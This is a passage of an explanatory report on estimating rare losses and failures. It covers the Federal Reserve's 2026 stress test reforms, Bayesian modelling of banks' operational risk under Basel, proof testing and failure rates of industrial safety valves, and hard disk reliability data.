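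Sarah Flowers, head of capital advocacy at the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that the plan was poor policy and inconsistent with the law and with the board's commitments to a federal court. Senator Elizabeth Warren, by contrast, shared Barr's dislike of greater predictability, saying that certainty "is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide".

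### The rules of September 2026

The Federal Reserve Board approved the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, with Barr dissenting (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The Federal Reserve will now invite comment every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models. It is also revising the test's calendar and its framework for designing scenarios.

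Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year instead of one, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

The other big change is that from 2028, if a bank is tested in two consecutive years, the board will calculate its buffer from the average of the two results. The board chose 2028 so that the average would include only results from models that had been through public comment. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets generally take the test only every other year, so the averaging will not usually apply to them.

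A little algebra shows why averaging steadies the buffer. If F is the projected fall in capital in a given year, the averaged figure changes from one year to the next by

(F₂₀₂₉ + F₂₀₂₈)/2 − (F₂₀₂₈ + F₂₀₂₇)/2 = (F₂₀₂₉ − F₂₀₂₇)/2

A two-year average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out, because the middle year counts equally in both averages. If the results vary randomly around a stable level, the typical yearly change is half as large as it would be without averaging, in line with the Federal Reserve's estimate.

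If risk is really rising, however, averaging delays the response. Suppose a bank's projected fall is 3 points for two years and then 5 points for two. Ignoring dividends, its buffer would previously have gone straight from 3% to 5%. With averaging, it rises to 4% and reaches 5% a year later. The Levy Economics Institute criticizes this delay, adding that it would come just as the test began to detect a danger it had missed. While projected falls are shrinking, as they have been since 2024, averaging keeps buffers slightly higher.

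Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the reforms address the wrong problem. In a proposal close to Barr's plan, he reportedly wants the Federal Reserve to stop setting capital with the tests, which he considers increasingly hollow, and to use them to find weaknesses and press banks to fix them.

### Comparing the tests with what happened

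Supervisors can check a projected stress loss directly only if something like the scenario happens. The 2009 test came closest. Its harsher scenario was meant to be worse than expected but turned out to be about as bad as the actual recession. Unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010 in the scenario, compared with actual averages of 9.3% and 9.6%. Supervisors projected that, under that scenario, the 19 firms tested would lose 9.1% of their loans over the two years. Loan losses across all US commercial banks peaked at about 3% a year, so the two-year total was no more than about 6%. The projection was probably too high, although the comparison covers different groups of banks and the government was supporting the economy heavily at the time.

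In the 2020 pandemic the gap was much wider. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April, far above the scenarios' usual 10% peak, yet banks' loan losses stayed below 1% a year. Government payments and suspended loan repayments kept many borrowers from defaulting. The models were based on recessions in which people who lost their jobs mostly lost their income too. So a scenario can match or even understate actual unemployment and still lead to the wrong loss estimate because it omits something else that affects losses.

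Both of those errors were on the safe side, but the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back a large share of US mortgages, understated the risk. Their regulator had published the whole test as a regulation. The test covered ten years of heavy mortgage defaults combined with large moves in interest rates. The companies were passing it not long before the government took control of them in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually put in nearly $190 billion.

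In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen compared the test's projections with actual mortgage losses and found two causes of the failure. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, even as the mortgage market changed, and its scenario assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each problem alone led the test to underestimate losses badly.

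Barr cites the case as a warning about tests that become formulaic. It supports his fear of stagnation better than his fear of gaming, since an outdated model and a mild scenario would have failed even if the companies had never seen them. The parallel with the Federal Reserve's tests is also inexact, because the Fed plans to revisit its scenarios every year and, according to KPMG (2025), its proposal included publishing full documentation of the models annually. Whether the models stay current depends on how often the board is willing to go through the comment process.

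Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, never took the Federal Reserve's stress test. It had grown past $100 billion in assets in 2021, but under the phase-in rules its first test was due in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of unrecognized losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity. After it sold other bonds at a loss and announced that it needed new capital, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

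The test would probably not have caught the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. In the main scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The scenario published a month before the bank failed also had rates falling sharply. Interest rates usually fall in a recession, so the choice was natural for a test about bad loans. But a bank exposed to rising rates could have passed easily, without its result reflecting that risk.

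Rates fall in the 2026 scenario too. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test now counts the extra income banks earn from high interest rates but leaves out much of the damage that high rates do to the value of their bonds. It wants the Federal Reserve to consider a recession with high inflation, in which rates stay up and depositors leave in search of better returns. The Federal Reserve has examined a scenario with both stagnation and inflation, one of several exploratory scenarios it ran after Barr became vice chair for supervision in 2022. The results did not directly affect any bank's capital requirement.

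## Operational risk: combining loss records with expert scenarios

Banks also lose money in ways that have little to do with recessions, such as when a trader hides losses, a payment system fails, or a court orders the bank to compensate customers it misled. The Basel Committee's Basel II rules call this operational risk and define it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

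Banks asked experts how often an imagined operational loss would happen and how much it would cost, whereas the Federal Reserve does not attach a frequency to its recession scenarios. With a frequency, a bank can combine a scenario with its loss records in a single estimate.

Banks needed the experts because their own records contain few of the losses that matter most. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, write that a bank typically has several years of data on losses above about $20,000, few or none of them very large. They give the example of an event that happens once in 100 years on average. From two years of records alone, most banks would estimate its frequency at zero, and a bank where it had happened once would estimate it at once every two years. Past records also can't show the effect of a fraud control the bank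 has just introduced.

Records of other banks' losses fill some of the gap. But the databases that banks can buy usually include only losses of at least $1 million, and they mix banks of very different sizes. They also tend to omit banks that collapsed, which may have had the worst losses.

### From single losses to a very bad year

Basel II offered three ways to set capital for operational risk. According to bankregblog's *Operational Risk Capital*, the simplest was 15% of a bank's gross income, averaged over three years. The second applied a fixed percentage to each of eight business lines. The third, the advanced measurement approach, let a bank use its own model, provided that the model drew on four inputs:

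- the bank's own loss data
- relevant losses at other banks
- scenario analysis, usually workshops in which staff review past losses, near misses and current controls, then estimate how often each kind of loss will occur and how large it will be
- factors that reflect the business environment and the bank's internal controls

Many banks turned these inputs into a capital figure with the loss distribution approach. The bank sorts its losses into cells, one for each combination of the eight business lines and seven types of event, which makes 56 in all. For each cell it chooses a frequency distribution for the number of losses in a year, and a severity distribution for the size of each loss. The frequency distribution is typically a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. A common choice for severity is the lognormal distribution, in which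 most losses are small and a few are enormous. If N losses occur in a year, with sizes X₁, X₂ and so on, then

yearly loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The bank finds the distribution of this total by simulation. A computer draws a number of losses from the frequency distribution, draws a size for each from the severity distribution, and adds up the sizes to get the total for one simulated year. If it simulates 100,000 years, the 99.9% quantile is the total that only 100 of those years exceed. Basel II applies the same 99.9% standard to loans.

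Basel II required banks to add up these quantiles across all the cells unless their models could account accurately for correlations. Shevchenko and Wüthrich consider the sum too conservative, because it amounts to assuming that every cell has an extreme loss in the same year.

### Updating an expert's estimate

Banks often combined their sources with improvised rules, such as a weighted average of internal and external loss rates using weights an expert picked. Shevchenko and Wüthrich recommended Bayesian inference instead. The expert's estimate becomes a prior distribution, which describes what the bank believes before it looks at its own losses. The bank then updates the prior with its recorded losses.

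In Shevchenko and Wüthrich's main example, an expert expects an average of 0.5 losses a year in one cell and sees a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. They represent this belief with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α × β. The expert's two estimates imply that α is about 3.407 and β about 0.147.

The gamma distribution is convenient because updating it with Poisson counts produces another gamma distribution. After n years with S losses in total, the new parameters are:

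new α = α + S

new β = β / (1 + nβ)

Multiplying the two gives the new expected number of losses a year, which is also a weighted average of the records and the expert's estimate:

expected frequency = w × (S / n) + (1 − w) × (α × β), where w = n / (n + 1/β)

Here 1/β is about 6.8, so the expert's opinion counts for as much as 6.8 years of records. A first year without a loss lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.44, and a second lowers it to 0.39.

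Shevchenko and Wüthrich then simulated 15 years of losses with a true rate of 0.6 a year, slightly worse than the expert thought. Applying the formula to their simulated losses gives:

| Years of records | Losses so far | Rate from records alone | Weight on records | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 37% | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 54% | 0.43 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.55 |
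| 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 67% | 0.64 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 69% | 0.61 |

The simulated bank had no losses in its first four years, which has a 9% chance at this loss rate. An estimate from its records alone would have been zero. The combined estimate of 0.32 was much closer to the true rate, though not as close as the expert's original guess. Six losses then occurred between years 11 and 14, and the estimate from records alone overshot the true rate by more than the combined estimate did.

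The more certain the expert claims to be, the more years of records it takes to outweigh the estimate. If the expert had given the same estimate with half the spread, it would have counted for as much as about 27 years of records instead of 6.8.

The same method works for the size of losses, but the records take much longer to outweigh the expert's opinion. In another of Shevchenko and Wüthrich's examples, an expert puts the average loss at 10 (say, $10 million), with a two-thirds chance that it is between 8 and 12. Individual losses vary so widely in this example that the opinion counts for as much as about 91 recorded losses. At 0.6 losses a year, a bank would need about 150 years to collect that many.

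Severity also has a large effect on the capital figure. With one such loss every two years, the bank loses $5 million in an average year, but its one-in-a-thousand-year loss is more than $400 million, over 80 times as much. For the corporate loan in the Basel credit formula, the ratio was 14. So the capital figure depends mostly on the part of the model where the bank has to rely on its experts.

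### Adding other banks' losses

Shevchenko and Wüthrich's method combines two sources at a time. In 2006, a risk executive told an interviewer that mixing internal with external data was still a big problem and that nobody seemed to have a solution. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) offered a solution that combines all three sources at once.

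In their version, the prior comes from the industry's losses, adjusted for each bank's volume of business, such as its gross income or number of transactions. The bank's own losses and its experts' opinions then update the prior. The model treats the opinions as estimates scattered around the bank's true loss rate. As the bank accumulates years of records, they come to outweigh the prior and the opinions. The opinions get more weight the less they scatter, and if they scatter very widely, the result is the same as with no experts.

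Lambrigger and his co-authors tried this on the same 15 simulated years. In the early years, their estimate was closer to the true rate than either the two-source estimate or the one from records alone, even when the expert's figure was clearly too low. But this is only weak evidence that the method works with optimistic experts. The simulated record began with four years without a loss, so even an optimistic expert's figure could move the estimate toward the true rate.

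De Jongh, de Wet and colleagues (2015), in *Combining Scenario and Historical Data in the Loss Distribution Approach*, added a measure of how well the scenarios agree with the recorded losses. For example, suppose a bank records five losses a year, and its experts expect one above $10 million every 20 years. Then one loss in 100 should be above $10 million. If the severity distribution that the bank fitted to its records puts only one in 400 above that level, the two estimates differ by a factor of four. Instead of hiding this difference in a weighted average, the bank can ask the experts to reconsider, or it can look for reasons why its records might be missing large losses.

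### Biased experts and unstable tails

The three-source model assumes that experts are right on average. Lambrigger and his co-authors concede that perhaps only the regulator could notice a bias, because nobody else sees the whole market. Asking more experts doesn't solve the problem, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

Banks also have a reason to prefer low estimates, which reduce the capital they must hold, and the experts usually work for the bank. A low estimate does more harm if its range is also narrow, because the narrow range makes it slow to correct.

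Shevchenko and Wüthrich argue that scenarios encourage business units to manage risk better. When a unit improves its controls, an expert can lower the risk estimate immediately, whereas loss records take years to show the effect. But a unit can also get a lower estimate for improvements that exist only on paper, until losses show otherwise.

Estimates of the largest losses are also unstable. For losses above some threshold, Shevchenko and Wüthrich use the Pareto distribution, in which one loss in 1,000 exceeds

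threshold × 1,000^(1/ξ)

The tail parameter ξ controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If ξ is 4, the one-in-1,000 loss is 5.6 times the threshold, and if ξ is 2, it is 32 times the threshold. If ξ is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. In their simulation, estimates of ξ from the records alone varied widely when there were few losses, while estimates that included an expert's prior were much more stable. They also suggest ruling out values of ξ below a chosen limit, which is 2 in their example.

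With few large losses on record, however, the steadiness comes mainly from the expert. The lower limit on ξ is also a judgment about losses the bank may never have seen, and setting it too high would make the capital requirement too low.

### Why regulators replaced the models

The Basel Committee decided that the models were too complex and that banks built them too differently for the results to be compared. In December 2017 it replaced all three Basel II methods with a single formula. The formula starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based on the income and expenses in its accounts. The bank multiplies this by a percentage that rises from 12% to 18% as the bank gets larger to get the business indicator component.

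Scenarios play no part in the new formula, but past losses can. The Committee's version multiplies the component by an internal loss multiplier:

multiplier = ln( e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss / business indicator component)^0.8 )

The average normally covers ten years. If 15 times the average loss equals the component, the multiplier is 1 and the loss record does not change the requirement. The multiplier rises to 1.24 if losses are twice that level and falls to 0.54 if the bank has had none. Like the Bayesian method, the formula blends a starting estimate with the bank's own record, and even a perfect record cannot bring the requirement near zero. But the starting estimate is the volume of business, and the Committee sets the weights, so a bank cannot lower its requirement by choosing an optimistic expert. National authorities may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which removes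 the banks' loss histories from the calculation.

US regulators proposed a version with the multiplier in July 2023. Travis Hill, then vice-chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a federal bank regulator, suspected that the proposal "overstates our ability to understand and predict operational risk", as Risk.net reported in *Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?*. His doubt applies at least as much to the internal models.

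### The US proposal of March 2026

The regulators' new proposal of March 19, 2026 drops the multiplier and ends the use of internal models for operational risk. Federal Reserve staff justify the second change in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026) by saying that a standard formula is simpler and gives more consistent requirements.

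Past losses still affect required capital in two small ways. A bank adds its operational losses to the part of the business indicator that covers income and expenses other than interest, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). The inputs are three-year averages, so if a $100 million loss simply adds to the indicator, it raises the average by $33 million. Even at Basel's top rate of 18%, that adds only $6 million to required capital, and the effect disappears after three years. The regulators would also cut the contribution of investment management and some other services by 70% relative to the Basel standard, because these lines of business have had lower operational risk in the past.

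The proposal would add an explicit operational risk charge for most of the very largest US banks. The standardized rules that currently determine their requirements include no such charge, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. These banks already hold some capital against operational losses through their stress buffers, because the Federal Reserve's stress test has included those losses in its projections. The Federal Reserve planned to cut the projected losses at the same time, and Aiken and colleagues expected total capital for operational risk to stay about the same.

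Banks say that some overlap would remain. The Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the largest US banks, asked the regulators in June to reduce it by applying a flat 12% to the business indicator. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, opposed the package because, together with the stress test changes, it would lower the largest banks' common equity requirements by 4.8%. He also wanted these banks to keep calculating their requirements in two ways, because different methods assess risk differently.

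The rule was still not final in early December 2026. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve it that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The March proposal set no date for banks to start using the rule. According to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026), the lack of a date makes it hard for risk teams to get the resources to prepare.

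## Safety shutdown systems: proof tests and field failure rates

A chemical plant operator can find out whether a safety device works by testing it on a schedule, while banks may wait decades to find out whether their estimates of large operational losses were right.

One such device is an emergency shutdown valve on a pipe that feeds a reactor. The valve normally stays open. If the pressure in the reactor rises too far, a sensor signals a controller, which releases the valve, and a spring pushes it shut. Engineers call the sensor, controller and valve together a safety instrumented system.

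If a shutdown valve closes when nothing is wrong, production stops and the operators notice at once. Engineers call this a safe failure, although restarting a plant has its own hazards. The failure is dangerous if the valve sticks open, closes too slowly or leaks when shut. Dangerous failures are usually hidden, because a stuck valve looks like a working one while both are open. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization, collects failure records from oil and gas facilities. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021) use these records in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* to estimate that automatic self-tests catch only about 5% of shutdown valves' dangerous failures. Most of the others stay hidden until somebody tests the valve or an emergency requires it to close.

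### How a proof test works

A proof test is a periodic test to find hidden failures so that the operator can repair them. To test the valve, a technician might simulate high pressure at the sensor, check that the valve closes, time the closure and measure any leakage. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) advises plants to record the condition of the equipment both as the technician found it and as the technician left it. Only the condition as found shows whether the valve would have worked in an emergency.

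A test to destruction has a different purpose. An engineer raises the load on a sample until it breaks, to learn how strong that type of valve is, and then scraps the sample. A proof test uses conditions no harsher than a real emergency, and often milder ones, and the valve goes back into service afterwards. (Proof loading, the deliberate loading of a structure, is a separate practice.)

Some devices work only once. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of canisters that smother an explosion with powder. Testing a canister would destroy it, so the operator needs other evidence that it works.

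A proof test shows only whether a particular valve works on the day of the test. Dividing the number of failures found across many tests by the valves' total hours in service gives a base rate for hidden failures.

### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that is rarely needed, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function will not work in an emergency.

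| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The plant's risk analysis determines which level a function needs. Suppose pressure in the reactor would rise too far once every ten years on average (an invented figure). If the shutdown's probability of failure on demand is 0.005, it would fail in an emergency 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. This is the identity from the first section with a single condition. Proof tests give evidence only about the probability of failure on demand, so engineers have to estimate the frequency of emergencies from the design and history of the process.

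### From a failure rate to a probability

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour and T the number of hours between proof tests. Right after a perfect test, the valve is known to work. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT just before the next test. If emergencies are equally likely at any time between tests, the average chance is half the maximum:

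average probability of failure on demand = λ × T / 2

Another way to see this is that a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose the valve has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and the plant tests it every year (8,760 hours). The average probability that it fails when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, or one in 228, which is within level 2. The probability reaches twice that, 0.0088, just before each test. Testing every two years would double the average, and testing every three years would raise it to 0.013 and lower the valve to level 1.

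The standards apply the level to the whole function, so the plant has to add the failure probabilities of the sensor and the controller to the valve's. The valve alone accounts for almost half of the 0.01 that level 2 allows.

### What happens when tests miss failures

Proof tests rarely find every dangerous hidden failure. Test coverage is the share of these failures that a test can detect. Green and Bell give typical reasons for low coverage, such as testing the system outside normal operating conditions or failing to check that a valve closes fully. A plant may also move the valve only part of the way to avoid stopping production. This partial-stroke test can reveal a stuck valve but not one that leaks when shut. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, puts typical coverage for valves between 50% and 95%.

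The share of dangerous failures that a proof test finds depends on the procedure. Ottermo and colleagues estimate that 45% of shutdown valves' dangerous failures are failures to close, 40% are slow closures and 15% are leaks. A technician who only checks that the valve eventually closes would therefore find about 45% of them. Timing the closure as well would raise the share to 85%, and finding the rest would require a leak test.

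A failure that the test misses stays in the valve until someone overhauls or replaces it. If c is the coverage and L is the number of hours until then, the formula becomes:

average probability of failure on demand = c × λ × T / 2 + (1 − c) × λ × L / 2

With 70% coverage and 15 years (131,400 hours) before replacement, the failures that the test can detect contribute 0.0031 and the 30% that it cannot detect contribute 0.0197, or 87% of the total. The total is about 0.023, or one in 44, which drops the valve to level 1. In the invented example with an emergency every ten years, the valve would now fail during an emergency about once every 440 years instead of once every 2,300.

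The system also becomes steadily less reliable, which the average does not show. The probability of failure averages 0.0044 in the first year, the same as with perfect tests, because no missed failures have built up yet. By the fifteenth year it averages about 0.04.

The operator can try to get back to level 2 in several ways:

| Change to the example | Average probability | Level |
|---|---|---|
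| None (70% coverage, yearly tests, replacement after 15 years) | 0.023 | 1 |
| Test every six months | 0.021 | 1 |
| Raise coverage to 90% | 0.0105 | 1 |
| Raise coverage to 95% | 0.0074 | 2 |
| Overhaul the valve fully every five years | 0.0096 | 2 |

Doubling the number of tests barely helps, because the technician repeats the same incomplete test. Merten makes the same point with an example in which the failure rate is two per million hours, but the published results are wrong. They put the valve at level 1 with 55% coverage and at level 2 with 95%. Merten's formula and inputs give 0.064 and 0.015, which are both in level 1, so even a yearly test with 95% coverage does not bring this valve to level 2.

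Coverage is also hard to verify. Green and Bell say that engineers can estimate it by listing the ways a device can fail and judging which of them the test would reveal. The test results cannot confirm the estimate, because failures that a test misses do not appear in them. A plant would need other evidence to check it, such as what mechanics find when they take old valves apart or how valves behave in real shutdowns.

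### Where the failure rate comes from

The rate of one per million hours was an assumption. In practice, engineers have three main sources for it.

Manufacturers often analyse a device part by part, estimate how often each part fails and add up the rates of the dangerous failures. Industry databases pool failures from many plants. A plant can also use its own maintenance records, which reflect its actual conditions but usually contain few failures.

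Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) write in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that manufacturers' predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of the rates observed in operation. One reason is that manufacturers may overestimate how many failures the self-tests catch. Another is that they frequently leave out failures caused by how a plant installs or runs the equipment. Hauge and colleagues find this omission understandable, since a manufacturer may not be to blame if unexpected sand jams a valve, but the plant still needs the valve to close. Each safety integrity level spans a factor of ten, so a tenfold error in the rate shifts the result by a whole level.

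Industry databases avoid much of this problem, but they don't all include the same failures. Norway's national survey of offshore risk mainly records the results of functional tests. Ottermo and colleagues warn that its rates may be too low for equipment such as valves, whose failures are also found between tests. Their own handbook is based mostly on operators' maintenance records. Equipment experts classified about 30,000 notifications and work orders from these records by hand.

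The shutdown valve records cover 1,846 valves at ten facilities, with 248 hidden dangerous failures between 2006 and 2019. The last column below shows the results of the simple formula, assuming perfect yearly tests.

| Group of valves | Failures observed | Rate per million hours | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facilities | 248 | 2.3 | 0.010 |
| Facility with the lowest rate | 21 | 1.1 | 0.005 |
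| Facility with the highest rate | 8 | 6.9 | 0.030 |
| Up to 1 inch across | 6 | 1.3 | 0.006 |
| Over 18 inches across | 34 | 7.0 | 0.031 |

Ottermo and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 2.6 for the overall rate. This interval describes the average valve in the database, and an individual plant's rate can easily fall outside it. The facilities with the lowest and highest rates have 90% intervals of about 0.7 to 1.5 and 3.3 to 12, calculated from their own failures. These intervals do not overlap, so chance alone does not explain the gap. A designer who uses the average of 2.3 for a new plant could be too pessimistic by a factor of two or too optimistic by a factor of three.

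The average also depends on judgment. Ottermo and colleagues gave less weight to facilities with a disproportionate number of failures, often from one recurring cause, and so counted 215 failures instead of 248. Counting them all would have given a rate of 2.7. The handbook's previous edition, from 2013, gave 1.9, based mainly on reviews of two facilities and some older data. The increase since then came from adding more facilities and does not show that valves have become less reliable.

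Vatn (2024) notes in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* that designers must start from generic failure rates, which may not reflect how new equipment performs. Once the plant is running, its operator can replace them with better estimates.

### Updating the rate and the test interval

SINTEF published a procedure for this in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008). SINTEF has since revised it, most recently in *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023).

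Once a year, the plant compares the number of hidden failures it has found with the number it expected:

expected failures = number of devices × hours in service × assumed rate

With 500 smoke detectors and an assumed failure rate of one per million hours, the plant can expect to find about four failures a year. If it finds more, it should look for the cause and consider testing more often. Some Norwegian oil companies had instead set a fixed target for the share of tests that end in failure. Hauge and Lundteigen advise against this because the share depends on the test interval. A detector tested every two years has twice as long to fail as one tested every year.

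The plant recalculates the failure rate about every three years. If the total hours in service multiplied by the number of failures exceeds three million, the plant may rely on its own record alone. Otherwise it combines that record with the rate assumed during design, using the kind of Bayesian updating that banks tried for operational losses.

In Hauge and Lundteigen's example, a plant has 35 blowdown valves, which release pressure in an emergency. The designers assumed 2.9 hidden failures per million hours. In three years, or about 920,000 valve-hours, the plant finds one. Its record alone gives 1.1 per million hours, but with a 90% interval from 0.06 to 5.2. By default, the procedure treats the uncertainty in the design rate as being as large as the rate itself. The design rate then counts as much as one failure in 345,000 hours:

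updated rate = (1 + 1) / (345,000 + 920,000) = 1.6 per million hours

The plant then changes the test interval in proportion. It had been testing the valves every 12 months, so the calculated interval is 12 × 2.9 / 1.6, or about 22 months. The procedure allows only certain intervals and always rounds towards the old one, which gives 18 months. The plant can at most double or halve the interval at one time, and the interval can't exceed 36 months.

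Doubling the time between tests requires stronger evidence. The failure rate from the plant's own record must be less than half the design rate, and its whole 90% confidence interval must lie below the design rate. If none of the 35 valves had failed in the three years, the upper bound would be 2.5 per million hours, just low enough for the plant to test every 24 months. A larger population makes it easier to qualify. Hauge and Lundteigen describe 800 smoke detectors that had two failures in two years, when the design rate of 0.8 per million hours implied 11. The confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 0.45 per million hours, well below the design rate, so the plant can consider doubling the time between tests.

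The rules for smaller changes are less strict. If the design rate for the 35 valves were exactly right, the plant would expect 2.7 failures in three years, but it would still have a 25% chance of finding one or none. The procedure would then lengthen the interval, even though the valves were no better than assumed. Moving to 18 months would raise the average probability of failure on demand by half. Because the plant keeps adding to the same record, it can correct the mistake later by shortening the interval again.

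More seriously, a weak test makes equipment look more reliable than it is. If a test detects only half of the hidden failures, the plant will record roughly half the true failure rate, and the procedure may then let the plant test less often. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore tell plants to check, before changing the test interval, whether their tests reveal every kind of hidden failure and whether staff have classified the failures correctly. They also ask whether the device might wear out before the next test.

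If several failures share a cause, such as a repeated calibration error, Hauge and Lundteigen recommend finding and removing that cause instead of testing more often.

### Failures outside the formula

Some devices are faulty from the first day, but in the simple formula they all start out working and fail at random. Hauge and colleagues describe a valve that closes in every test but whose actuator (the mechanism that moves it) is too weak to close it against the high pressure of a real emergency. Another example is a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas in through a special port, so they never notice that the main opening is blocked.

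IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate probabilities for random hardware failures, but to deal with errors in design, installation and operation mainly through good procedures. Hauge and colleagues think the calculation should include both, because such errors can be the largest source of failures. Failure rates from field records already include some of the failures these errors cause. For faults that no proof test can detect, SINTEF's method adds a separate probability, which does not depend on the test interval. If one valve in 200 had too weak an actuator (an invented figure), this would add 0.005 to the average probability of failure on demand, more than the 0.0044 from random failures with yearly tests. It is difficult to estimate how common such faults are, because they appear only in real emergencies.

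Common causes matter most when a plant installs a second valve as a backup. Suppose two of the valves from the first example are in series, so that closing either one stops the flow, and the plant tests both perfectly once a year. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is (λt)², which averages (λT)² / 3 = 0.000026, low enough for level 4. But the same corrosion or maintenance mistake can disable both. Ottermo and colleagues estimate that 8% of shutdown valve failures have a cause that also disables the other valve in a pair. These failures add 0.08 × 0.0044 = 0.00035 to the average probability, about 14 times as much as the independent failures, and lower the pair to level 3. The second valve still helps a lot, but adding a third of the same kind would help much less.

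Testing can also cause failures. A technician may forget to remove an override after a test, or leave a sensor cut off from the process it measures. If this happened after one test in 500 and nobody noticed until the next test, it would add 0.002 to the average probability that the system fails when needed, however often the plant tested. Frequent tests wear out equipment too.

Sometimes a plant also keeps running while a device is out of service for testing. If each test takes d hours, the device is unavailable for a share d/T of the time, and the total becomes

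λ × T / 2 + d / T

which is smallest when T = √(2d/λ). With one failure per million hours and eight hours per test, the best interval is 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. Testing more often than that would make the plant less safe. The calculation is unnecessary if the plant stops production during the test or protects the process in some other way.

### Hard disks in use

Hard disks allow a much larger comparison of manufacturers' failure rates with field records, and their failures are usually easier to notice. *Disk Failures in the Real World* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) uses replacement records for about 100,000 disks at large computing sites. The manufacturers' data sheets gave a mean time to failure of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so at most 0.88% of the disks should have failed each year. But the sites typically replaced more than 1% a year. Rates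 of 2% to 4% were common, and one reached 13%.

A replaced disk has not necessarily failed by the manufacturer's definition, so different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. The replacement rate still determines how many spare disks the site needs to buy. Schroeder and Gibson also found that replacements were correlated over time, and that a model with a constant failure rate did not fit them well. If safety devices behave the same way, backups will fail together more often than a calculation that assumes independent failures would predict.

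The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes failure rates for its disks every quarter. In *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, Doyle (2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 disks for April to June 2026, an annual rate of 1.73%, up from 1.24% in the previous quarter. A rate of 1.73% corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 506,000 hours, half the lowest figure on the data sheets from 2007.

As with the valves, failure rates varied widely around the average. One 12-terabyte model, on average seven years old, failed at a rate of 7.63% a year, while a 22-terabyte model less than two years old failed at 0.55%. Age does not explain all of the variation, since a 24-terabyte model only a year old failed at 3.3%.

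These rates also depend on how Backblaze counts failures and treats its disks. In its first-quarter report, Backblaze (2026) acknowledged that it had probably undercounted disks that fail on their first day, because its software records a failure only if the disk was present the day before. It had also found that some disks had a fault linked to being switched off and on, so it switched the affected systems off less often and stopped sending them new data. This kept the failure rate lower than it would otherwise have been.

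## Buildings and bridges: design loads and reliability targets

Technicians can test a shutdown valve every year, but engineers rarely load a finished building hard enough to learn how strong it is, because the test could damage it. Instead, they usually calculate whether the design would hold under heavier loads and with weaker materials than they expect.

In Europe, the rules for this calculation are in the Eurocodes, ten standards from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. The first, *Eurocode* (2002), sets out the general method.

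### From statistics to a margin

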